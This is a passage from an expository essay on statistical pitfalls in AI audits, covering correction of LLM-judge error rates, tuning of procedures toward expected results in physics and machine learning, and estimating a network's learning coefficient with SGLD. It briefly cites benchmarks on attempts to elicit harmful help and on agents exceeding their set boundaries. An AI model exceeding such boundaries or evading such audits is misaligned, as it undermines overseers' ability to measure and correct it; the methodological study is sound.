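In the harmful-answers example, a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 gives a bias of −0.98 × 0.02/0.85, or −2.3 points, which turns 2 percent into −0.3 percent. For Gemma, the formula predicts a bias of about −46 points, most of the error that Fiedler observed. Gemma's J was only 0.38, so the correction multiplied the mismatch by 2.6.

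Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check can reveal a problem with a shared correction but can't rule one out. In mathematics, the two models were almost level (+0.3 points) and the check showed no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large. PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem either. Fiedler proved that when PPI++ has to use another model's labels, only λ = 1/J removes the bias, and this value makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

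Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied upgrades from one version to the next, the case developers face most often. Li had three judges decide which of 250 software issues each of 35 public configurations of a coding agent had fixed, with the projects' own tests as the reference. Across 20 planned pairs of versions, the judges' raw verdicts missed the true difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's results with error rates from the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

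Some of this is noise, because the judges' J was low and the correction amplifies noise too. Li therefore simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the version. The correction made the error 1.7 times as large on average for the simulated judges and 5.2 times as large for the real ones, so much of the increase came from real differences in error rates between versions. On the same issue, the real judges accepted failed code from stronger agents more often than failed code from weaker ones. If that holds elsewhere, a correction calibrated on last year's model will tend to overstate the performance of a stronger model this year.

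Error rates can also change with the mix of content. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 attempts to make models give harmful help, and the automated evaluator matched their labels 89.0 percent of the time. It missed 33 percent of the successful attempts in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity. An auditor who used one overall sensitivity would undercount the successful attempts against a model that fails mainly in biology.

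The remedy is to label a large enough sample of each audited model's own answers. In Fiedler's biology test, each model had its own labels but J was low, and the Rogan-Gladen interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ correctly estimated a positive difference, at +14.9, but its interval excluded the true value of +4.8. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calibrated the scorer separately for two test conditions, which changed the estimated difference between them from +0.113 to +0.032. The study's primary rater put it at +0.070. With 48 labelled rows per condition, the corrected interval included zero. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks per pair of versions, PPI++ intervals contained the reference difference about 94 percent of the time but were only 5 percent narrower than intervals from the labels alone.

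### An audit with negative rates

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) includes a correction that visibly failed, because it produced negative hallucination rates. Four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a recommendation counted as a hallucination if the item wasn't in the catalogue. Models often use alternative titles for real items, so Ravikumar had a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, look for a match, and checked the judge against 201 human labels. For toys, the correction changed the judge's hallucination rates from 49.3 to 61.0 percent across the models to 44.4 to 65.4 percent. For films, the judge's rates were 0.6 to 2.7 percent, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

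Ravikumar blames the estimate of specificity, which here means the share of invented titles that the judge rejects. That estimate was based on three labelled film titles. The judge rejected all three, but a judge that rejects only 37 percent of invented titles would still reject three out of three one time in twenty.

The published counts imply that the judge also rejected 1 of the 40 real film titles, or 2.5 percent. With that error rate, even a model that never invented a film would appear to hallucinate 2.5 percent of the time. Three of the four models scored below that, so their corrected rates are negative for any specificity at which the judge beats chance. The 2.5 percent estimate is based on a single rejected title, and it may also be too high because Ravikumar chose titles for labelling partly by the judge's verdict. If people label most of the rejected titles but few of the accepted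 ones, wrongly rejected titles are overrepresented in the sample. *Counting the Uncounted* deals with this by weighting each label according to how likely the sampling was to select it.

Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for them, takes a similar approach with a judge known to flag too many violations. It reports the violations that software can verify as a lower bound, then the judge's raw estimate, and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. Readers can see how much the correction changes the rate, but the raw estimate still has its known bias.

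### Rewriting the judge's prompt

An auditor who thinks 6.7 percent looks too high might skip the correction and rewrite the judge's prompt until the rate seems right. The auditor would then be choosing a prompt because its result looks plausible, and would no longer know the judge's error rates, which were measured only with the original prompt.

Suppose the auditor stops at a prompt that gives 2 percent, which happens to be the true rate. The new judge might be very accurate, or it might miss half of the harmful answers and flag 1 percent of the harmless ones, which also gives about 2 percent. If the next model had a true rate of 6 percent, a judge with those error rates would report about 4 percent.

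A prompt can also change what the judge measures. Li asked judges whether customer-service agents had "followed the policy", while the benchmark's reference checked only whether the final database was correct. The policy included a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, often cited the rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations. On retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude, although GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse on the database check. For a company that cares about the rule, though, the stricter judge may be more accurate.

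Prompt tuning is sound when the auditor uses human labels to choose a prompt, then measures that prompt's error rates on labels not used in the choice. If an auditor tests 20 prompts on 100 labelled answers, each prompt has a true accuracy of 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent, the best one will score about 95 percent by luck, but only about 90 percent on new labels. Li followed the first half of this practice by testing prompts only on 40 development tasks, separate from the 250 used in the study.

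The labels also have to be independent of the judge. Ravikumar discarded an early round in which the human annotator could choose only from catalogue entries supplied by the matching software under test. The annotator never saw matches that the software had failed to find, so the software appeared to miss nothing.

Under these conditions, tuning helps. A prompt that raises J narrows the interval around the corrected rate, and the auditor can also choose which error to reduce. MLCommons tuned its ensemble to miss few hazardous responses, accepted more false flags as a result, and published both rates. PPI++ is also tuned, since it uses the data to help choose λ. But the formula for λ is designed only to reduce variance, and Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen independently of the human labels. Using the same labels to set λ can introduce a small bias, which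 shrinks as the number of labels grows.

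## Tuning a procedure until its results look plausible

An auditor tuning a judge's prompt can choose the version that produces a rate that looks right or the version whose verdicts best match human labels. The same choice arises for any measuring procedure with settings.

### Three rules for choosing settings

One rule for choosing settings is *agreement with reference cases*. The analyst runs the procedure under several settings on objects whose true values they know, and keeps the setting with the smallest error. They then measure the remaining error on fresh reference cases, as they would after tuning a judge's prompt.

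Another rule relies on an *internal diagnostic*, a property of the run that indicates whether the procedure worked as intended. A common one is the *trace*, a plot of the estimate over the course of the run. If the estimate is still climbing at the end, the run was too short. The analyst can check this without knowing the true value, but a diagnostic detects only some kinds of failure. In the earlier example of a model with 40 common answers and 10,000 rare ones, the count of distinct answers usually reaches 40 within a few hundred draws and then stays flat, so the trace looks perfect even though the count is far too low.

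Under the remaining rule, *agreement with expectation*, the analyst keeps the setting whose result is closest to the answer that they or their client expected, or that was predicted in earlier publications. The criticism of tuned estimators applies only to this rule.

An analyst can start by choosing settings with a diagnostic and end up choosing the result closest to what they expected. Suppose they try ten settings, and five give flat traces, with results of 13, 18, 21, 25 and 27. The diagnostic gives no reason to prefer any of the five. If the analyst expects about 10, then 13 will look best, and they can truthfully write that the trace was stable. Whether a trace is flat is also a matter of judgement. The analyst might accept a slight slope at 13 but extend the run at 27 to be safe, or might examine the trace only when a result is surprising. All of this can happen with samplers that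 estimate a network's complexity. An analyst can prevent it by fixing the threshold for "flat" in advance, applying it to every run and reporting all the results that pass, which here range from 13 to 27.

### Ten settings and one expectation

Suppose the true value is 20, and ten defensible settings give results that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6. A typical set would be 11, 13, 15, 18, 19, 21, 22, 25, 27 and 29. An analyst who expects 10 and picks the nearest result reports 11.

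The error bar on the chosen run comes from repeating the measurement at that one setting, so it leaves out the variation between settings and the analyst's choice among them. If the standard error is 1, the analyst reports 11 ± 1, with a 95 percent interval from about 9 to 13, even though the true value is nine standard errors away.

If the ten results are independent draws from a bell curve, and the analyst always expects 10 and picks the result nearest to it, we can calculate what happens over many such analyses.

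| True value | Average reported value | Typical error of the report | Typical error of a setting picked at random | Error of writing down 10 without measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 6 | 10 |

When the true value rises from 10 to 20, the reported value rises by only 1.7 on average, and the analyst does little better than someone who skipped the measurement and wrote down 10. Trying more settings makes this worse. With 100 settings and a true value of 20, the result nearest 10 is on average only 0.3 away from it.

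When an analyst's expectation is right, choosing the procedure whose results best match it cuts the typical error from 6 to 0.9, which may be why experienced analysts trust the habit. But that accuracy comes from the expectation, so the measurement can't be independent evidence for the expectation.

Selection also makes results look more consistent than they are. If many teams measured this object and each picked one setting at random, their results would have a standard deviation of 6. If they all expected 10 and chose settings to match, the standard deviation would be 2.6, and an outsider could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

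### Physical constants

Physicists have long remeasured the same quantities with better instruments, so they can check how far off earlier results were. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) compared earlier results with later ones and found that stated uncertainties were usually too small. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7 percent of the errors fell outside the 98 percent intervals, instead of the expected 2 percent. In seven other groups, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

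One example is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was wrong by 0.6 percent, or three of its standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Another is a parameter describing a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing known about the experimental procedures explains the gap.

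Overconfident error bars don't prove that researchers tuned their results toward an expected value. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty. For seven physical constants, 14 percent of pairs differed by more than three combined uncertainties, whereas a bell curve would give 0.27 percent. The figure was 23 percent in comparisons where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. Those laboratories had no shared answer to aim for, so ordinary unrecognised errors can produce large disagreements without tuning.

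Results that agree too well are better evidence of tuning. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a case that Henrion and Fischhoff found. Experimenters who compared the theoretical unit of electrical resistance with the version kept by the US standards bureau knew that the ratio should be 1. Given their own error bars, the chance of their results clustering so tightly around 1 was 1 in 200. Measurements of the speed of light also clustered around one value for years, then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Between 1935 and 1941 they converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's. In Bailey's much larger collection, too, physics measurements agree more closely when their publication dates are close together. Bailey notes that shared methods could also cause this, so the trend alone can't distinguish expectation from a common technical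 flaw.

In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron called the *g-factor*. They expected 1 and found 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Jeng cites the historian Peter Galison's suggestion that Einstein and de Haas corrected the systematic errors that raised their result and left alone those that lowered it.

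Such a sequence of corrections can make a result worse even when each one fixes a real bug. Suppose a program contains two bugs, one that adds 4 to the result and one that subtracts 4. They cancel, so the program correctly returns 20. An analyst who expects 10 keeps searching, finds the bug that adds 4, and fixes it. The result falls to 16. If the analyst takes this as progress and stops looking, the other bug remains and the program returns the wrong answer.

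### Choices made in good faith

Psychologists have studied the same habit in their own field. In *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986) describe confirmation bias as researchers revising their procedures until they get the result their theory predicted. The choices in designing and analysing a study that make this possible, such as how many people to test, which outcome to report, and what to adjust for, are now called *researcher degrees of freedom*.

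In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used simulations and two real experiments to show how easily these freedoms produce evidence for a false claim. In one experiment, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or the instrumental "Kalimba". After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other, with p = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4 percent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientific “freedom” and the Fountain of Youth* explains that these ages came from birth dates, so the data supported the claim that a song had made people younger.

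The p-value of 0.040 is valid only if the researchers would have run this one test whatever the data looked like. If they could choose among ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Simmons and colleagues propose disclosure as a remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers.

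Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test, if the details of that test depended on the data. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, gives the example of someone who notices a striking pattern among men but not women, and so tests only the men. With different data, they would have run a different test. Decisions about cleaning the data before the analysis can depend on the data in the same way.

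Suppose that in the ten-settings example the truth is still 20, but the analyst tries one setting at a time and stops at the first result between 5 and 15, which seems close enough to 10. About one analyst in five stops after the first run. These analysts can truthfully say they never compared settings, but their reports average 11.9 because they would have continued if the result had been 22. An outsider couldn't detect this from a log of completed runs. They would need to know what the analyst planned to do after a surprising result, which is one reason to ask analysts to specify their procedure in advance.

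### Blind analysis

Some physicists deal with this by hiding the result until they have made all their analysis choices, a practice called *blind analysis*. Jeng describes a case from the search for free quarks, particles with a charge of one third or two thirds of the electron's. William Fairbank's group measured the charge on small niobium spheres and found −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 electron charges, with error bars between 0.007 and 0.033, which closely matched −1/3, 0 and +1/3. However, other experimenters couldn't find free quarks, and turning Fairbank's raw data into charges took long and complex calculations.

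The group therefore added a random offset to the original data and redid the calculations without knowing its size. They revealed and removed the offset only when they had finished. The charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, each with an error bar of 0.02, which fits neither quarks nor any other major theory. It isn't clear which steps in the calculation had pushed the results towards thirds, but the group no longer had support for its claim.

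In the ten-settings example, a colleague could secretly add 37 to every result. The analyst would see 48, 50, 52, 55, 56, 58, 59, 62, 64 and 66, and could not tell which original result was closest to 10. They would have to choose a setting for another reason or report the whole range.

Blinding removes the influence of the analyst's expectations, but not any bias that all the settings share. It also prevents the analyst from noticing an absurd result until the end, so the team needs to decide beforehand what it will do if one appears. An AI auditor who compares several models could ask a colleague to replace the models' names with codes, although some may be recognizable by their writing style.

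### Searching for a wanted explanation

Machine learning makes this kind of selection easy, because software can try thousands of settings. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) examines such selection in explanations of models. These explanations commonly use *SHAP values*, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, so that a bank could say how much income or age contributed to a credit decision. Equally accurate models can have different SHAP values. In *X-hacking*, an analyst searches among such models for one that gives the explanation they want.

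For each of 23 datasets, Sharma and colleagues trained a standard model, noted its most important input, and ran an automated model-building program for an hour. They counted a model as defensible if it performed at least as well as the standard one, and looked for defensible models in which that input was no longer among the top three. They found none in about a third of the datasets. In roughly another third, the input had dropped out of the top three in almost every model that beat the standard one.

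A search designed to find such models was faster, succeeding within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets and in under six minutes for 14 of those. In a longer experiment, Sharma and colleagues tried for 12 hours to reduce the importance of each of 92 inputs and failed for 20. The direction of an effect could also change. On a heart disease dataset, several models more accurate than the standard one associated greater height with lower risk, whereas the standard model and others showed a positive association or none.

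The more information an input shares with the others, the more an analyst can change its apparent importance without making the model less accurate. For example, if a dataset contains height in both centimetres and inches, a model can use either one and be just as accurate, so the analyst can shift importance from one to the other. The analyst can't do this without losing accuracy if all the inputs are independent.

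These results don't all point to manipulation. When nearly every better model disagrees with the standard one about which input matters most, the standard model is the outlier, and an analyst who reports a different explanation may be right. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer rebuild many plausible models and plot a histogram of their explanations to see where the reported one falls. A value in the extreme tail is suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation. In the ten-settings example, an analyst who picked a setting at random would have a one-in-ten chance of reporting 11, the lowest result. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

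### Searching for a model that looks fair

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall describe a similar problem in tests for discrimination. They measured *demographic disparity*, here the difference between the rates at which a model makes favourable decisions for men and women. They trained four types of model to keep this difference small, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

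On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average disparity of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of each of the other three model types. But on its best division its disparity was 6.7 points, the lowest of the four. A company that reported only this division could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression's average disparity was 9.2 points and its best was 0.8. Reporting only the best division would make logistic regression look much fairer than it is. But choosing logistic regression would make the decisions only slightly less fair, because the other types averaged between 8.1 and 8.9 points.

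A developer could do this accidentally by testing on only one split of the data. Averaging over ten splits corrects for a lucky draw, but not for a change of population. When Black and colleagues trained logistic regression on data from one part of Boston, its disparity was 8.7 points on test data from that part and 30.6 points on data from another. They recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run.

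### Choosing prompts, software and random seeds

Developers who report benchmark scores have similar freedom. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogue 44 practices that can distort reported results. They use "hacking" for choosing among shared experimental settings after seeing the results, and give several examples of how much the choice can matter:

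- **Prompts.** A better prompting strategy can add about 10 percentage points on hard tasks.
- **Evaluation software.** Llama-65B, a model from Meta, scored about 30 percent lower on the MMLU benchmark with one testing program than with two others, because of very subtle differences in how the prompts were formatted.
- **Random seeds.** The best of 10,000 seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, produced a spurious gain of 1.82 percent on the image benchmark ImageNet.

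Leech and colleagues judge that someone could choose the best prompt after the fact by accident, but not the best software or seed. They set out to show that such practices exist and don't estimate how common they are, so readers can't use their catalogue of these practices to work out how much to discount a typical score.

They also hold that it is "essentially never acceptable" to optimise any part of an evaluation procedure. Taken literally, this would rule out even tuning a judge's prompt against human labels. A ban on tuning also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that giving every model the same prompt can favour some of them, because prompts that help one model may not help another. But an evaluator who can choose a prompt for each model can favour the one they want to win. The rule for choosing prompts therefore matters more than whether the evaluator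 tunes at all.

### When checking a setting is expensive

Sometimes an analyst wants reference cases but can't practically obtain them. *Data attribution* methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. An auditor might use one to find the documents behind a harmful answer. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies how much these estimates depend on the methods' settings.

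To test a method, researchers train new copies of the model on random subsets of the data and record each copy's output. They predict that output by adding up the method's scores for the examples in the subset. The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the rankings of the predicted and actual outputs agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each experiment, and such tests can require hundreds or thousands.

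Many of the methods use a formula of this form:

influence of example i = −gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹hᵢ

Here g describes how the output changes as the model's parameters change, hᵢ does the same for the model's error on example i, F summarises these changes over all the training data, and I is the identity matrix. The analyst chooses the value of λ, the *regularisation*, which is included partly because F often can't be inverted without it. In a direction where F has the value s, the formula multiplies by 1/(s + λ). If s is 0.0001, the multiplier is 10,000 with no regularisation and 99 with λ = 0.01. So a small change in λ can greatly affect which training examples appear influential.

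Wang and colleagues tested several methods on two image datasets and one text dataset. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled one method's score. The best settings also differed between datasets. One method worked best on handwritten digits with a copy of the model saved after five passes through the training data, but the same choice did poorly on another image dataset. An analyst therefore can't simply tune a method once and reuse the settings.

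TRAK, a popular method, compresses the gradients (the g and hᵢ in the formula) to save computation. Its designers had found that less compression could lower the score, even though it discards less information. Wang and colleagues traced this to poorly tuned regularisation and showed that, with a suitable λ, less compression did improve the score. The default λ in their experiments with TRAK was zero, so an auditor who left the settings alone to avoid tuning would have kept a poor value.

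Without the money for retraining, an analyst may be tempted to judge a setting by whether the top-ranked training examples look related to the output. Wang and colleagues offer a cheaper check, a number ξ that they can calculate from the original model alone:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃), where tₖ is the sum of w/(s + λ)ᵏ over all directions

The weight w of each direction depends on s and on how strongly the output changes in that direction. When λ is much larger than every s that matters, all the denominators are nearly equal and ξ is close to 1. When λ is small and the values of s vary widely, ξ is much lower. The analyst picks the λ that brings the average ξ closest to 0.5.

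Wang and colleagues checked this internal diagnostic against reference cases. They compared the chosen λ with scores from retrained models in six combinations of dataset, model and compression, using two attribution methods. The chosen λ generally did much better than no regularisation, and in many cases it was close to the best available. No version of a rival rule based on F alone worked consistently.

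The theory behind ξ only partly justifies the threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues proved that raising λ improves a measure closely related to the score as long as another quantity exceeds ξ. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they left it out. They used 0.5 because it worked in their experiments, as did 0.4 and 0.6. Their models were far smaller than today's leading language models, for which the threshold might not work.

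### When plausibility is good evidence

Expert judgement does catch mistakes. In one comparison that Bailey describes, a laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, when the true value was about 31. Anyone who works with such samples would question that figure. Physicists were also right to doubt early evidence that neutrinos travel faster than light. That claim was reported at six standard deviations but was dropped before publication. When a result contradicts what many independent experiments support, an error in the new measurement is often the more likely explanation.

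An impossible figure can also expose a faulty correction in an AI audit, as the negative rates of harmful answers and hallucinations did. But if the laboratory's mistake had given 35 instead of 139,352, nobody would have questioned the result.

An expectation can also be real information, and statisticians have an open way to use it. Suppose a single run gives 20, with a standard uncertainty of 6 that includes the choice of setting, and experts have good reason to expect 10 with a standard uncertainty of 2. Weighting each value by one over its squared uncertainty gives

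(20/6² + 10/2²) / (1/6² + 1/2²) = 11.0

with a standard uncertainty of 1.9. This is the same figure that the analyst with ten settings reported. The difference is that a reader can see how much of it came from the experts. Someone who thinks their uncertainty should be 6 can redo the calculation and get 15. If the analyst had instead picked the run that gave 11, the reader couldn't separate the measurement from the expectation.

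The calculation depends on the experts' stated uncertainty of 2 being accurate. They could support that figure with earlier predictions about similar objects, written down before anyone knew the results. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the true values should lie within one stated uncertainty of the prediction. For a new AI model, such a record would come mostly from older models, so it would provide the least evidence about what has changed.

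Experts who reject a result as implausible should also be able to point to a fault that others can verify without looking at the result. In the 1850s, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of gases predicted that a gas's viscosity doesn't depend on its density. George Stokes told him that pendulum experiments had already shown otherwise. Maxwell continued anyway, and his own experiments later confirmed the prediction over a wide range of densities. Jeng recounts that Stokes then found that his analysis of the pendulum data had assumed the relationship it seemed to prove. Maxwell was right to trust his theory, but the new experiments and the discovery of a specific mistake in the old analysis settled the matter. If he had instead adjusted the pendulum analysis until it agreed with his theory, he would have reached the correct answer, but the agreement would not have been evidence for it.

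Finding real faults is not enough if experts look for them only in surprising results, as the example of the two bugs shows. An audit organisation could test its experts by planting 40 bugs in its software, 20 that push results towards the expected value and 20 that push them away from it. If the experts found 18 of the bugs that push results away but only 4 of the others, 16 of the 18 remaining bugs would push results towards the expected value.

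## Measuring a network's complexity with a tuned sampler

Reference cases are hardest to find for a network's internal properties. One such property is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which measures a trained network's complexity. Researchers estimate it by randomly changing the network's internal numbers and recording how much worse its predictions become. The result depends on the size of the random changes and on several other settings. Mathematicians have worked out the true LLC for one artificial family of networks, but nobody knows it for a language model, so researchers have to choose the settings for language models without a reference case.

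### The volume of nearby solutions

Training adjusts a network's *parameters*, or weights, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the data. Many parameter settings close to the final one usually do almost as well. Suppose we accept every nearby setting whose loss is within ε of the trained network's, and then make ε smaller. The volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

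and the exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it. They built on Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*, which deals with models in which different parameter settings can produce the same function. The exact law has another factor, (−log ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the *multiplicity*. The factor disappears when m is 1.

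With two parameters, we can work out λ by hand. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)², an increase in one parameter can cancel a decrease in the other. The acceptable settings then form a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ = 1/2. Each independent direction adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises as a square along it, 1/4 if the loss rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't change. A network with d parameters has λ = d/2 if the loss rises as a square in every independent direction. Most neural networks are *degenerate*, meaning that the loss rises more slowly or stays flat in many directions, so their λ is lower.

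### What an auditor might use it for

The LLC can distinguish networks with the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, but the estimated LLC was lower with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum. Those networks were also more accurate on new images.

An auditor would probably be more interested in how the LLC changes during training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, although the estimate used only training data. If large models behave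 like this, an auditor with access to *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could look for sudden changes in the LLC and find out what the model had learned at those points, without having to guess in advance which ability to test.

### The estimator and its settings

The standard estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (E[L(w)] − L(w₀))

Here w₀ is the trained network, L is the loss, n is the number of data points and β is a setting called the *inverse temperature*. E[L(w)] is the average loss over parameter settings w drawn at random near w₀, with probability proportional to

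exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w₀|²)

The first term favours settings with low loss, and the second favours settings close to w₀. Its strength, γ, is the *localisation*.

We can see why this gives λ by ignoring γ and writing e for the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds L(w₀). If the volume of settings with excess below ε grows as ε^λ, the density of settings at excess e is proportional to e^(λ−1). Multiplying that density by exp(−nβe) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The estimator multiplies this mean by nβ, which leaves λ.

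The hard part is drawing the random settings. Lau and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which starts at w₀ and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2)·[nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √η·ξ

The gradient ∇L_B, computed on a small random batch of data, moves the network towards lower loss. The γ term pulls it back towards w₀, and the last term adds fresh random noise ξ to every parameter. The resulting sequence of parameter settings is called a *chain*. The analyst averages the loss along the chain, usually after discarding the early part.

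| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain hardly leaves w₀ and the estimate is near zero | The chain samples the wrong distribution or diverges |
| Localisation γ | The chain wanders off to unrelated parameter settings | The pull decides where the chain goes and the loss hardly matters |
| Inverse temperature nβ | The chain may cross into the neighbourhood of another solution | The chain moves little and the estimate is noisy |
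| Chain length | The estimate still reflects the starting point | The computation costs more |

Computing time limits how many combinations of sampler settings an analyst can try. A single estimate in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) took about three and a half hours on one high-end processor, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and chains of only 100 steps.

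### What theory guarantees

Watanabe proved that the bias of this estimator vanishes as the amount of data grows without limit, provided β is proportional to 1/log n. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) restate it in *From Global to Local*, the theorem also requires the starting point to be a local minimum of the loss, the parameters to stay in a bounded region, and the average to come from the correct distribution.

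For a finite amount of data, Cullen and colleagues derive a leading bias of −(m − 1)/log(nβ). With a multiplicity m of 2 and nβ = 10,000, this is about −0.11, which hardly matters for a network with an LLC in the thousands. They also describe how to reduce the bias by estimating λ at several temperatures and extrapolating. If sampling were perfect, the estimator would come close to having a known bias.

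SGLD samples only approximately, though, and the proofs that it approaches the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by one matrix after another, violate this assumption. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows cubically with just two layers. Mathematicians had already proved that a basic version of the algorithm, with exact gradients, diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The γ term discourages large moves but sets no hard boundary, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover the estimator in practice either.

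The sampler's bias is easy to calculate when the loss is exactly quadratic and the distribution is therefore Gaussian. A direction in which the loss is ½hu², with curvature h, should contribute 1/2. A long SGLD chain with exact gradients gives instead

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) × 1/(1 − η(nβh + γ)/4)

The first fraction is below 1, so localisation makes the estimate too low. The second is above 1, so finite steps make the estimate too high. The chain diverges when η(nβh + γ) reaches 4.

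These two errors can cancel. As an example, we can apply the values that Urdshals and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, to an invented network with six soft directions of curvature 10 and one stiff direction of curvature 1,000. The network's true LLC is 3.5.

| Step size η | Six soft directions | One stiff direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.00005 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 2.31 |
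| 0.0001 | 1.52 | 2.04 | 3.56 |
| 0.00012 | 1.53 | 5.44 | 6.97 |
| *True contribution* | *3.00* | *0.50* | *3.50* |

An analyst who used this network as a reference case would choose a step size of 0.0001 and find almost no error. On a network with four soft directions and three stiff ones, which also has a true LLC of 3.5, the same settings would give an estimate of 7.1. More accurate sampling wouldn't fix this, because shrinking the step size only removes the error that was offsetting the effect of localisation.

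To use this formula on a real network, an analyst would need to know the curvature in every direction, and the loss would have to be quadratic. In degenerate landscapes the loss often isn't quadratic, and no comparable formula exists.

### Networks with a known answer

Deep linear networks are useful reference cases because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. For example, a network made of two 2-by-2 matrices has eight weights. If its task is to output zero and all its weights are zero, the formula gives λ = 1.5. If only one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, the loss grows quadratically in the four weights of the zero matrix and is flat in the other directions, so λ = 2. Both networks compute the same function perfectly, and half the parameter count is 4 for each.

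Lau and colleagues had compared SGLD with Aoyagi's formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. However, the formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, and they tested randomly generated ones, so it gave them only a lower bound on the true LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks whose exact LLC they knew. One group, with up to about 100 million parameters, consisted of the most degenerate solutions. The other consisted of more typical solutions, limited to around 10,000 parameters because calculating their true LLC takes a lot of computation.

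All five samplers compared were right on average at some step size, but many of plain SGLD's estimates diverged at the step sizes where its average was right. Two samplers that adapt the step for each parameter, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often.

SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC of the most degenerate networks but was accurate for typical ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC of typical networks. Suppose a network becomes more degenerate during training and its true LLC falls from 100 to 90. If SGLD is accurate at first and later underestimates by 10 percent, its estimate falls from 100 to 81, a drop almost twice as large as the true one.

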